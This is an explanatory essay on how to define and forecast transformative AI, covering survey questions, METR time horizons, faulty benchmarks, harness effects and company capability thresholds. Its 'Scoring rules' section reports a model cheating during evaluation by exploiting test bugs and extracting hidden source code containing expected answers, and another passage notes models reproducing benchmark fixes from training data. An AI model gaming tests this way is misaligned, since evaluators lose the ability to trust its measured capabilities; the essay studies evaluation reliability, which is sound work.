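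The outcome depends on the world as well as the system. The same model could transform a country where firms adopt it quickly, but change little in one where firms can't get enough computers to run it. A forecast of transformative AI is therefore partly a forecast of laws, investment and public opinion.

One proposed definition counts software as transformative if it would make the world economy grow ten times as fast, assuming that people used it wherever it was profitable. That assumption deals with slow adoption, but it is still unclear when to attribute the growth to software. If growth sped up tenfold while software's share of the economy stayed the same, many other causes might be equally important. The definition also excludes changes that worry many people. An economy growing by 1% a year would be only about 4.5 times as large after 150 years, yet in that time AI could make a society's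 values or rulers permanent.

A short METR briefing lists several competing definitions of "artificial general intelligence". OpenAI's 2018 charter defines it as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, while other definitions require $100 billion in profits or 10% growth in world output. METR itself uses the term for AI that can do nearly all non-physical work as well as an expert, including difficult projects that take months. The profit figure is verifiable, but a company might earn that much without changing society. Any definition that requires generality is also poorly suited to forecasting whether a narrow system will come first, because it excludes narrow systems.

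### What a good target needs

Ideally, a target event would matter in itself or closely track something that does, and forecasters would have some way to estimate its date. It also helps if the event is simple or concrete, and if it depends only on what AI can do. These aims conflict. A transformation of society matters, but it depends on much besides AI. Forecasting a benchmark score avoids most of that problem, but the score may not matter.

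The available evidence also limits the choice. Comparing the computation used to train AI with estimates of the brain's computation might suggest when AI will reach humanlike ability, while models of economic growth suggest when economic changes will happen. A forecaster can't easily use either method for the other purpose.

Even with a clear target, people can answer different questions without noticing. One may give the date when AI could do a task, and another the date when someone will use it for that task. They may differ over whether to assume that no catastrophe happens first, or that safety concerns won't slow progress. Some report their own impression, while others adjust theirs towards the views of people they respect. A survey should specify which date to give, what to assume, and whether to adjust for other people's views.

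Someone preparing for transformative AI may also learn more from a forecast of the order in which several earlier capabilities will arrive, and the time between them, than from a single date for the final capability.

### Karnofsky's PASTA

In *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1*, Karnofsky proposed a more specific target, PASTA, or "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement". PASTA is AI that can essentially automate all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology. He wanted to avoid the debate over artificial general intelligence because he thought something narrower could be enough to make this the most important century in history.

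PASTA can be one system or a collection. Karnofsky expected developers to train different systems for different roles, such as writing papers or criticising designs, and then "manager" systems to allocate the work. Companies would build many of these for commercial reasons. At some point, a set of them would be able to do everything in science and technology that had required a person.

He expected this to be transformative because the supply of human minds limits innovation, and the human population grows slowly. People could copy AI systems much faster. If the systems also found cheaper ways to make more of themselves, more ideas would lead to more systems, which would produce still more ideas.

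The target is narrower in subject than "all human work" but still requires a wide range of abilities. It covers all the activities in that subject, including laboratory work and building equipment, and Epoch AI found that fewer than half of a medical scientist's tasks require only abstract reasoning. No single narrow system could meet the definition, though a collection of them could.

The critic who compared the growth figures also objected that the definition of PASTA doesn't specify how large the speed-up has to be. A scientist from the past might say that computers have already automated most of science, since they now do the calculations, illustrations and simulations. The rest could be automated just as gradually. Going from 90% to 99% could take years, with growth staying at familiar rates.

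If people still have to do a tenth of the work and can't do it any faster, research can speed up at most tenfold. If they have to do only a hundredth, the limit is a hundredfold. Going from 90% to 99% automation therefore multiplies the limit by ten, as all the earlier automation did. But if that step took 20 years, the limit would rise by about 12% a year, which is fast but not sudden.

Karnofsky agreed that "transformative AI" was not a suitable concept to give professional forecasters, but he thought it referred to something important that nobody had described better. He believed that enough automation would make science advance faster than it ever has, though he didn't consider this self-evident. The critic's objection is valid when PASTA is used as a forecasting target, because two people could agree on how much AI had automated and still disagree about whether PASTA had arrived.

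A forecast would be clearer if it stated the size of the speed-up. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a pilot study that asked whether AI progress in the next few years could fit the advances of 2018–2024 into two years. This question specifies a threefold speed-up and a period for comparison. Experts in AI forecasting gave a median probability of 20%, and superforecasters, who are skilled generalists, gave 8%. People would still have to agree on how to measure six years of AI progress.

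### Every task or every job

Another approach is to choose a capability so demanding that nobody could doubt its importance. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed 352 machine learning researchers in 2016. They asked most respondents when unaided machines would be able to do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They asked the rest when machines could do the same for every occupation, a question they described as "logically similar".

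The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of the first within 45 years and of the second within 122 years. AI Impacts has repeated the survey three times. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2022 and 2023 results, and AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the latest edition. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (Portfolio, 2026), a Hungarian news article, AI Impacts collected the latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026, when they were about 21 months old.

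| Year of survey | Even odds for every task | Even odds for every occupation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do all or nearly all occupations. Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap between the forecasts for tasks and occupations, but they suggest several possibilities. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations came after others about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and respondents also had to name a job likely to be among the last automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have made full automation seem harder. Some people may also have considered physical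 work only when they read "occupations", or assumed that automating an occupation required employers to adopt the machines.

The last misunderstanding, confusing feasibility with adoption, is easy to make even though the 2023 questionnaire included the instruction "think feasibility, not adoption" in both versions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, describes the automation of all occupations as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. If people who study forecasts can misread the question, some busy respondents probably did too.

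The 2016 answers about AI research are harder to reconcile. Researchers who had studied in Asia expected machines to be able to do every task in 30 years, but the job of AI researcher only in 109 years. Those who had studied in North America expected 74 and about 124 years. If AI research is one of the tasks that human workers do, machines can't do every task decades before they can do AI research. These answers are a poor guide to whether AI research will be transformed first.

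The way a question is asked can also change the forecast date, even when the event is the same. Grace and colleagues asked half of their respondents for the year when the probability would reach 50%, and the other half for the probability by particular years. In 2023, the first group's answers implied that the probability of AI being able to do every task would reach 50% in 17 years, and the second group's implied 34 years. Nobody knows which method is more accurate, so the published date gives them equal weight.

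AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* suggests combining the questions about tasks and occupations. The median expert then gives a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. The usual summary of the same survey gives a 50% chance by 2047 because it uses only the answers about tasks. Combining the questions prevents people from picking the more exciting date, but it is useful only if both questions describe the same event.

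A weaker definition should produce an earlier date. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, had asked about machines that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Their respondents gave even odds of such machines by around 2040–2050, about 10 to 20 years earlier than the other survey's 2016 forecast for every task. The two surveys had different respondents, so the definition may not explain the whole difference.

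Requiring machines to do every task also sets the target too late for most purposes, because a system could transform science or warfare while people were still better at something unimportant. The phrase "unaided machines" also doesn't specify whether one system must do all the tasks or many systems could do them between them, a distinction that the 2018 survey of conference attendees made.

AI usually takes over parts of a job, and firms then reorganise the rest, so the occupations on a list made today may no longer exist when someone tries to check it. Counting the hours of human labour needed to make a particular product would avoid this problem for something simple, such as a pencil, but would be much harder for software, which changes from year to year.

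### Narrower targets and their dates

Some forecasters ask instead when AI will be able to replace 99% of current fully remote jobs. This definition excludes physical work and limits the list to jobs that exist now. However, the forecast date depends heavily on the last few percent of jobs. If the share of jobs AI can do follows an S-shaped (logistic) curve, going from 90% to 99% takes slightly longer than going from 50% to 90%. People may also keep some of the last jobs for reasons unrelated to AI's ability, such as legal responsibility or a client's wish to deal with a person.

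Metaculus, a forecasting website, has a question on "weakly general AI" that sets a much lower bar. A single system must pass several tests that a typical college-educated person could easily complete. One is a conversation test, of the kind used for the Loebner Silver Prize, in which the system must convince judges that it is human. Another requires a score in the top quarter on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam. The system must also explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge after less than 100 hours of play.

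These criteria are fairly crisp, but the title has led some people to mistakenly cite the question as a forecast of fully general AI. Current models can solve far harder mathematics than the SAT's, so the date now depends mainly on the other tests and on whether anyone gives them all to one system. A system could meet every requirement without transforming anything, or could transform biology and still fail because it can't play Atari games.

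The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of AI experts and superforecasters. Its definition of AGI requires AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, based on a survey in April and May 2026, also reports when the panel expects AI to complete long software tasks.

| Target | What AI has to do | Median date |
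|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI (Metaculus, July 2026) | Pass a set of fairly easy tests with one system | August 2028 |
| Long software tasks (Forecasting Research Institute) | Succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert at least eight hours | 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters |
| AGI (Forecasting Research Institute) | Outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 for experts, 2047 for superforecasters, if it arrives before 2100 |

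Metaculus also has a more demanding question on the "first general AI system", for which the median was October 2032. The experts' two dates in the table are 20 years apart, so a headline could defensibly give either 2030 or 2050 as the year they expect "advanced AI". The 2050 date is a median that assumes most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median chance of that agreement was 80%, so the two answers together imply only about a 40% chance by 2050.

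The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses the "automated coder" as a target, meaning AI that could do all the programming at a leading AI company. This target suits people who expect AI research to be transformed first. It is also close to the time horizon of AI models, which METR already measures. But a forecaster has to decide how long a time horizon an automated coder needs. In April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project cut his requirement from three years to one.

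That change alone brings the forecast forward. A three-year horizon is about 1.6 doublings longer than a one-year horizon, so if horizons double every four months, the shorter requirement is met a little over six months sooner. The definition of an automated coder stayed the same, and only its proxy measurement changed. The target also does not specify how well AI must choose research questions, the part of AI research where current systems are weakest.

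### Crisp questions and relevant ones

One forecaster preferred the vague term "transformative AI" to a measurable target because he wanted to know how long people have to influence how AI turns out, for example by solving the problem of keeping it under human control. A date for replacing 99% of remote jobs wouldn't tell him that without a second forecast of how it relates to the deadline for influencing AI. He also thought that people would spend their effort estimating the difficulty of automating the last 1% of jobs, which has little bearing on his question.

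The choice can be written as a formula. Let C be the crisp event and R the relevant one, both by some date. Then

P(R) = P(R | C) × P(C) + P(R | not C) × (1 − P(C)).

Suppose someone thinks there is a 40% chance that AI will be able to replace 99% of remote jobs by 2035. They think society has an 80% chance of being transformed by then if AI can do this and a 30% chance if it can't. Their probability of transformation is 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6, or 50%. Resolving the crisp question about remote jobs would settle only the 40% estimate. The 80% and 30% would still be judgements, which forecasters who skip the crisp question also make but don't write down.

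A crisp question is most useful when the estimated chance of transformation differs greatly depending on whether AI has the capability. If the chance were 80% with the capability and 70% without it, learning whether AI had it would change the forecast very little. Supporters of the narrow-first view should expect a similarly small gap for remote jobs, because they think AI could transform society before it can do most of them. On the general-first view, the gap should be much larger, so the same question can be a good proxy for one side and a poor one for the other.

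The defence of vague terms is therefore only partly convincing. A vague target is reasonable for someone's own planning, since they know roughly what they mean by it, but it works badly when several people want to compare forecasts or find out who was right. A forecaster can serve both purposes by publishing a date for the event that matters, a date for a precisely defined event, and how they assume the two are connected.

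Asking several precise questions also makes a forecast depend less on any one proxy. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses a survey in which people predicted AI progress over one year. The questions were meant to track something like the "AI 2027 worldview", in which automating AI research leads to a surge in capabilities and a range of risks to humanity. A series of results could show whether events were moving in the direction that view predicts, though no single result could confirm or refute it.

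The baseline for a precise question can go out of date quickly. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked for the longest time horizon any model would reach at 80% success by the end of 2026. The longest was 1.5 hours when the survey began on April 20, and all three groups, including the public, gave median forecasts between 3 and 3.5 hours. METR added a newer model to its results on May 8, before the survey closed, so early and late respondents may not have had the same information.

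### An example from drug discovery

The forecast "AI speeds up drug discovery tenfold" is ambiguous because "tenfold" could refer to the time needed to find a drug, the number of drugs found each year or the cost of each one. A company could find ten times as many drugs by spending ten times as much. Time per drug is closest to the ordinary meaning of "speeds up".

"Discovery" also needs an end point. Suppose that finding a promising compound takes four years and clinical trials take another ten. If discovery ends with an approved medicine, AI that found compounds instantly would cut the total from 14 years to 10, a speed-up of only 1.4 times. If discovery ends when a compound is ready for the safety studies that regulators require before human trials, a tenfold speed-up would cut four years to about five months. The specification here uses the earlier end point.

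Eight further choices turn the claim into a question that someone could settle. The particular numbers are examples.

| Choice | Specification |
|---|---|
| System | Any AI system or combination of systems. The judges also record whether the main system can do unrelated work. |
| Inputs | All published research, and a protein that contributes to a disease and has no drug in development against it. An independent body draws the proteins at random from a list. |
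| Human help | People carry out experiments and can refuse unsafe ones. AI chooses every compound to make and every test to run. |
| Budget | No more than the median cost of the baseline projects, after inflation. This includes the cost of running the AI but not of training it. |
| Baseline | The time by which half of comparable projects begun in 2010–2019 had found a suitable compound. The judges publish this before forecasting opens. |
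| Success rate | At least 15 of 30 projects find a suitable compound within a tenth of the baseline time. |
| Date | The projects start by 31 December 2031, and the question closes a year later. |
| Judge | Three medicinal chemists, who send the compounds to an independent laboratory and apply written standards for strength and toxicity. |

The baseline has to count failed projects. Otherwise the comparison would include AI's failures but leave out those of earlier human teams. If fewer than half of the earlier projects ever succeeded, the 50% standard would have no baseline, and the judges would have to choose a lower percentage. Registering the AI projects before they start prevents companies from reporting only the successes.

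The resolution criteria, the written rules for deciding the answer, also have to cover the case where nobody runs 30 such projects. The judges could then void the question or answer "no". If the rule is to void it, forecasters estimate what AI could do, but if the rule is to answer "no", they also have to estimate whether anyone will try.

### Which choices move the probability most

The end point probably matters most. With the illustrative times above, no improvement in AI could deliver an approved medicine ten times as fast unless the trials also became much shorter. An earlier end point makes a "yes" answer possible but less important, because faster discovery of compounds would not transform medicine by itself if the compounds then waited ten years for trials.

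The next thing to specify is how much humans will help, which largely determines what kind of system can succeed. If people choose the experiments and AI only predicts which compounds will bind to a protein, a narrow program like AlphaFold could be enough. If AI has to plan the whole project, as in the specification above, it needs broad scientific judgement. If it also has to do the laboratory work, it needs robots. Two forecasters could both predict a tenfold speed-up but disagree about whether a narrow system will achieve it, only because they assumed different amounts of human help.

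The required success rate can matter almost as much. Suppose each of 30 projects independently has a 60% chance of success. The chance that at least 15 succeed is about 90%, but the chance that at least 24 succeed is about 2%. Real projects would share the same AI and its weaknesses, so their results would be correlated and the contrast would be less extreme.

The rule for what happens if nobody attempts the task can also change the forecast. A forecaster might think there is a 30% chance that companies will run the projects that would test the AI, and a 60% chance that the AI will succeed if they do. The probability of "yes" is then 60% if judges void an untested question, but 18% (30% × 60%) if they resolve it as "no".

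Specifying the proteins affects the result because companies would otherwise pick easy ones. A later deadline raises the probability by an amount that depends on how fast AI is improving. The budget probably matters less, unless the AI is very expensive to run or needs many more experiments than a human team.

The choice of judge matters much more when the answer is a matter of opinion than when the criteria are exact. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of its expert panel, LEAP, what share of the panel would say in 2030 that a "rapid" scenario best described the state of AI. The average answer was 23%. The institute first reported this as the probability of rapid progress, then corrected the wording after criticism, according to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*. An expert who was certain that progress would be moderate could still have answered 23% if they expected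 that share of their colleagues to choose the rapid scenario.

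## Turning a transformative task into a test

The drug discovery specification could settle a forecast, but only after 30 projects had run for months. A developer that has to decide within weeks whether to release a model can't wait that long. METR's *AGI* defines AGI to include projects lasting months, and AGI in that sense is even harder to test. One success might be luck, so a direct test would need many such projects, with skilled people doing the same work for comparison.

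Other tasks have no agreed answer. Experts may disagree for years about whether a research question was worth asking. Some tasks are also too dangerous to run. For example, testing whether AI can help a novice make a pathogen would involve a novice making one.

Testers therefore use proxies, which are measurable substitutes for the task. A proxy can mislead because of the scoring rules, faults in the test tasks, the software around the model, or the outcome testers choose to count. Evidence published in 2026 includes an example of each.

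### How a time horizon works

The best-known proxy for long tasks is the time horizon, which METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR first pays professionals to do each task and averages the times of those who succeed. It estimates the time for some tasks where it has no reliable human result. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the human time. The curve can be written as

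P(t) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β).

Here t is the time a skilled human needs, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 2 hours and β is 1, the model should succeed on 67% of one-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon would be 30 minutes.

The horizon measures how difficult tasks are, not how long the model works on them, and AI agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that the model has a 50% chance of succeeding on every two-hour task. When METR gave GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

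METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can check the answers. In a note on the limits of the measure, METR (2026) reports that horizons are similar in mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight. For making coffee in the real world, the horizon of Claude 4.5 Sonnet was about two minutes. A forecaster who treats a software horizon as a measure of general AI ability could therefore be wrong by a factor of 40 to 100 on some tasks.

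Even within software, the people METR times are more like new contractors than employees who know the project, so an eight-hour horizon is less than a day's work for an experienced employee. Agents also do much worse when people judge the whole result than when they are scored by automatic checks.

### Why the measure fails above 16 hours

To locate a model's horizon, METR needs tasks that the model usually completes and tasks that it usually fails. METR (2026) expanded its collection to 228 tasks in January, but only 31 take a person eight hours or more. If a model completes most of those too, the task length at which its success rate falls to 50% is longer than nearly all the tasks in the collection. The estimate then depends on the assumed shape of the curve and on a few long tasks, any of which might be flawed. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

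Errors in the human times make this worse. METR (2026) estimated in March that correcting for these errors might lower the 50% horizons of leading models by about 30%, but it could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

Longer tasks are the obvious remedy, but they are expensive because one human attempt at a 40-hour task takes a professional a full working week, and METR needs several successful attempts to estimate the completion time reliably. In its February progress report, METR (2026) already described the enlarged collection as nearly saturated. By November, METR had added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America.

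The connection to real work remains uncertain. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons on actual work than METR's chart suggests. He also says the 80% horizon on OpenAI's internal tasks grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of the chart predicted. His analysis uses little or no data from Anthropic, which has not published comparable figures, and a few months is a short period for a trend. But real work is closer to a transformative task than a self-contained exercise is, so his evidence deserves more weight than METR's chart where they conflict.

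### Scoring rules

When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended on how METR counted cheating. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software.

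| Treatment of cheating | Estimated 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

A model's measured success rate depends on how testers count cheating. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at a task, of which three are honest successes, five are cheats and two are honest failures. Its success rate is 30% if cheats count as failures, 60% if testers exclude them, and 80% if they count as successes. In METR's evaluation, excluding cheats also removed all the data for several informative long tasks, which is why the estimate that excludes them is so uncertain.

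The rule changes how the model ranks. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that the lowest figure puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. The highest figure equals almost seven weeks of full-time human work.

METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Its usual rule makes sense if the goal is research, since copying a hidden answer contributes nothing new. But the rule can understate ability, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to complete it honestly. For cyberattacks, finding an unintended way through a system may be the skill testers want to measure. Testers therefore have to specify which methods count before they run the test.

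### Faulty tasks

A test can also mislead when its tasks are flawed. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from open-source projects, each with hidden tests that check the model's solution. OpenAI helped create it in 2024 by having engineers remove unsuitable problems from an earlier set. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported an audit in which at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that one of OpenAI's models had not solved consistently in 64 attempts.

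They found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5%, the tests required details that the problem didn't call for. One set of tests, for instance, imported a function by a name that appeared nowhere in the description, so a correct program that named the function differently would fail. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that nobody had requested.

The faulty problems amount to about 82 of the full 500, or 16%. If no model could solve them, the highest possible score would be about 84%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%. AI progress therefore appeared to slow partly because few problems that a model could fairly solve remained unsolved.

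A model could pass some of the faulty problems if it had seen the answers in training. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible, and its reasoning on one of them drew on knowledge of later release notes. OpenAI then had another model question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. All three could reproduce the original fix or details of the problem statement for some tasks.

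OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-bench Pro, and later audited that too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated pipeline with a researcher's final review flagged 200 tasks, and a panel of engineers flagged 249. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

The best score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed broken tasks that make up at least about 10% of the whole set. Some broken tasks have tests so lax that an incomplete solution passes. Broken tasks can therefore make a model look better or worse than it is, so adding a fixed amount to the score won't correct it.

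### The software around the model

A language model needs other software, which testers call a harness, to pass it information, carry out its actions and manage its memory. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules and goals the player has to work out. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the model's launch-day scores as 62.7% with ARC Prize's Standard harness and 99.9% with its Provider Adapter.

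The Standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. These features preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense long conversations so that it can build on earlier work. The better result also cost less, about $19,000 instead of $26,000.

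The harness mattered more than how much the model reasoned. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% through the adapter with reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than it scored at maximum effort in the Standard harness.

The dispute began in July, when OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argued that the official set-up was holding back GPT-5.6 Sol. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that a standard set-up without company-specific settings keeps comparisons fair. After Astra's launch, many accounts compared its 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's official 7.8%, although the figures came from different harnesses. TNW acknowledges that it made the same comparison.

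The Standard harness is better for comparing models or tracking progress, because the software stays the same. A test of whether AI can perform a transformative task should allow the best available software, since anyone attempting the task for real would use it. A low score with a basic harness is therefore weak evidence that a capability is absent. A high score shows only that the model and its software can do the test. ARC Prize says that its games, which have fixed rules and clear goals, do not represent the complexity of the real world.

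### The choice of endpoint

Researchers face a similar problem in tests with people, where they have to choose which outcome, or endpoint, to count. In February 2026, Hong and colleagues published a randomised trial of whether language models help novices with laboratory work related to making a virus. The 153 participants had either language models or only the internet. The primary endpoint was completing the whole workflow, which 5.2% of the language model group did, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group.

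AI gave no detectable help on that endpoint. But the percentages represent about four and five people, so the trial could easily have missed a useful effect. Hong and colleagues pooled the individual tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, though the uncertainty interval included the possibility of no gain.

A gain of that size could matter a lot over several steps. Suppose a workflow has three independent steps and novices have a 40% chance of completing each. About 6% would finish all three. If AI raised each chance to 56%, nearly 18% would finish. The trial found no increase this large, which could mean the true gain was smaller, the same people tended to fail at several steps, or chance played a large part.

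The whole workflow is closer to the danger people want to measure, but so few novices complete it that a trial would need many more participants to give a clear answer. Individual tasks provide more data, but success at one doesn't show that someone could make a weapon. The trial also used models from mid-2025, which newer models had already surpassed by the time the results appeared.

### Capability thresholds as specifications

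AI companies have to act on evidence of this quality. Their safety policies set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a company has said it will apply stronger safeguards. The table summarises thresholds from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

| Area | Anthropic | OpenAI (April 2025 version) | Google DeepMind (September 2025 version) |
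|---|---|---|---|
| AI research | AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one | Critical: fully automated research, or a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | AI progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" because of AI |
| Cyber | No formal threshold in the 2025 policy | Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems "without human intervention" | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
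| Chemical or biological weapons | Significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use them (2025 policy) | High: "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices in making known threats | Enough help to actors with low or medium resources to add expected harm "at severe scale" |

Anthropic's entry for AI research follows Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* Most of the thresholds are less precise than the specification for drug discovery. Informed people could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether help was "meaningful" or harm was "severe". OpenAI's biological threshold does state a baseline, the tools available in 2021, but Hong and colleagues used a different one, a control group with access to the internet of 2025.

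Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both reworded their thresholds for AI research. Anthropic's 2024 policy defined a dramatic acceleration as a year in which effective training computation, a measure that also counts better algorithms, grew as much as it had in two average years between 2018 and 2024. Anthropic estimated average growth at about 35 times a year, so the threshold was about 35², or roughly 1,000 times, in one year. Google DeepMind's February 2025 version gave a twofold speed-up over 2020–2024 as an example of a substantial acceleration. The September version dropped the number and the dates, which made it easier to apply to new evidence but harder for outsiders to check.

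The thresholds also differ in how much they require. A lasting doubling of the pace of progress would meet Anthropic's threshold for AI research but fall well short of OpenAI's Critical level, which requires roughly a fivefold speed-up or full automation. The same measurement could therefore lead one company to strengthen its safeguards and another to continue as before.

OpenAI's policy combines automated tests with deeper expert investigation. An internal safety group then makes a recommendation, and the company's leaders decide. Google DeepMind runs tests intended to give early warning that a model is approaching a threshold. In both cases, people have to judge how the proxy tests relate to the threshold's wording. OpenAI says it considers faulty coding tasks a safety problem because benchmark results inform these decisions.

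METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much an evaluation can depend on judgement. METR had no reliable time horizon for the model, but still concluded that it did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. METR based this conclusion on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend, which suggested that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

### The September 2026 decisions

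OpenAI announced in August that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra would reach the Critical level in cyber. On 1 September, it classified Astra as its first model at that level and limited access to the full cyber abilities. Being unable to rule out a capability requires much less evidence than demonstrating it. This lower standard suits a threshold that testers can't safely check in full, since a complete demonstration would involve attacking real critical systems.

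OpenAI's launch page also reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. A perfect score is good evidence that a model is strong, but it can't show how far the model's ability extends beyond the test or whether the model could defeat defenders who respond. Judging whether Astra meets the threshold as worded therefore requires evidence from more realistic attacks and an interpretation of "many" well-defended systems.

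The central question about Claude Opus 5.5, released three weeks later, was how much it would speed up AI research. METR (2026) examined whether using the model would now dramatically accelerate research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while Anthropic was developing the model. METR had access for 10 business days and used five tasks, including a constrained competition to train a small language model quickly and a set of conceptual arguments to assess. It said the work was not meant to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies.

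According to Zvi, Anthropic estimated in the model's system card that the speed-up was at least 1.5 times, so the true figure could have been two or more. Anthropic said in its August risk report that its models had not reached the threshold, and it did not announce until November that the threshold had been met. In between, the estimate rose to 1.7 in the system card for Haiku 5.5 and to 1.9 in METR's longer investigation. Infobae reports that METR's figure was higher because it included new models that Anthropic had not released.

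Ajeya Cotra of METR thought the investigation suggested Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up research, ETV Bharat reports. These positions are compatible, because a company can be unsure how large an effect is and still have enough evidence to act on it.

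### Measuring a twofold speed-up

If a threshold requires a twofold speed-up attributable to AI, it isn't enough to show that progress has doubled. Someone also has to estimate how fast research would now be going without AI. Let T be the current pace divided by the earlier pace, and let s be the share of the increase that AI caused. The factor by which AI speeds up research is then

A = T/(1 + (1 − s)(T − 1)).

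METR used benchmark scores to estimate that total progress was 1.9 times its earlier pace (T), and it attributed roughly 80% of the increase to AI (s). Without AI, the pace would have been 1.18 times the earlier one, so AI made research about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. If s stays at 80%, total progress would have to reach about 2.7 times its earlier pace before AI alone accounted for a doubling. A policy that counts any doubling would therefore take effect much sooner than one that counts only AI's contribution.

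T also depends on which models testers include. METR's estimate fell to 1.4 when METR added other developers' models, and Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports two explanations that METR considered. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

The measured speed-up also depends on the baseline. METR compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, whereas Anthropic's 2024 policy used 2018–2024. If progress was 1.3 times as fast in METR's baseline period as in Anthropic's, a speed-up of 1.9 against METR's baseline would be about 2.5 against Anthropic's.

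The share caused by AI is harder to estimate, because nobody can observe the same company without AI. Asking staff is easy but unreliable. The Indian Express notes that Anthropic's employees reported a roughly twelvefold productivity gain, double what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier, yet progress at the company did not double again in those months.

An experiment would provide better evidence. Anthropic could randomly assign some research projects to use its latest models and others models from a year earlier. It would decide in advance what improvement each project had to achieve, give both groups the same computers, and compare how long they took. Even so, the group with older models would benefit from software and ideas that colleagues had produced with the newer ones, which would make AI's effect look smaller than it is. A company also has few projects as large as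 training a new leading model, and it may not want to slow any of them down for an experiment.

The two claims that METR examined for Opus 5.5 would need different experiments. The first is that AI has already sped up research, but testers may learn whether this is true only after the faster research has produced a more dangerous model. The second is that a new model would speed up research. Testing this claim is more useful for deciding on safeguards, but testers have to predict the answer from short trials or from the trend.

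A threshold should also specify how confident the company has to be. METR's 95% interval for the acceleration in benchmark scores ran from 1.5 to 2.8 times. These results would have triggered safeguards that apply unless the evidence rules out a doubling, but not safeguards that apply only if the evidence rules out anything less than a doubling.

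## Choosing a transformative task to aim at

Forethought asks which kind of transformative AI will come first. A developer can try to influence this by choosing one task that would greatly improve the world's prospects and building AI to do it.

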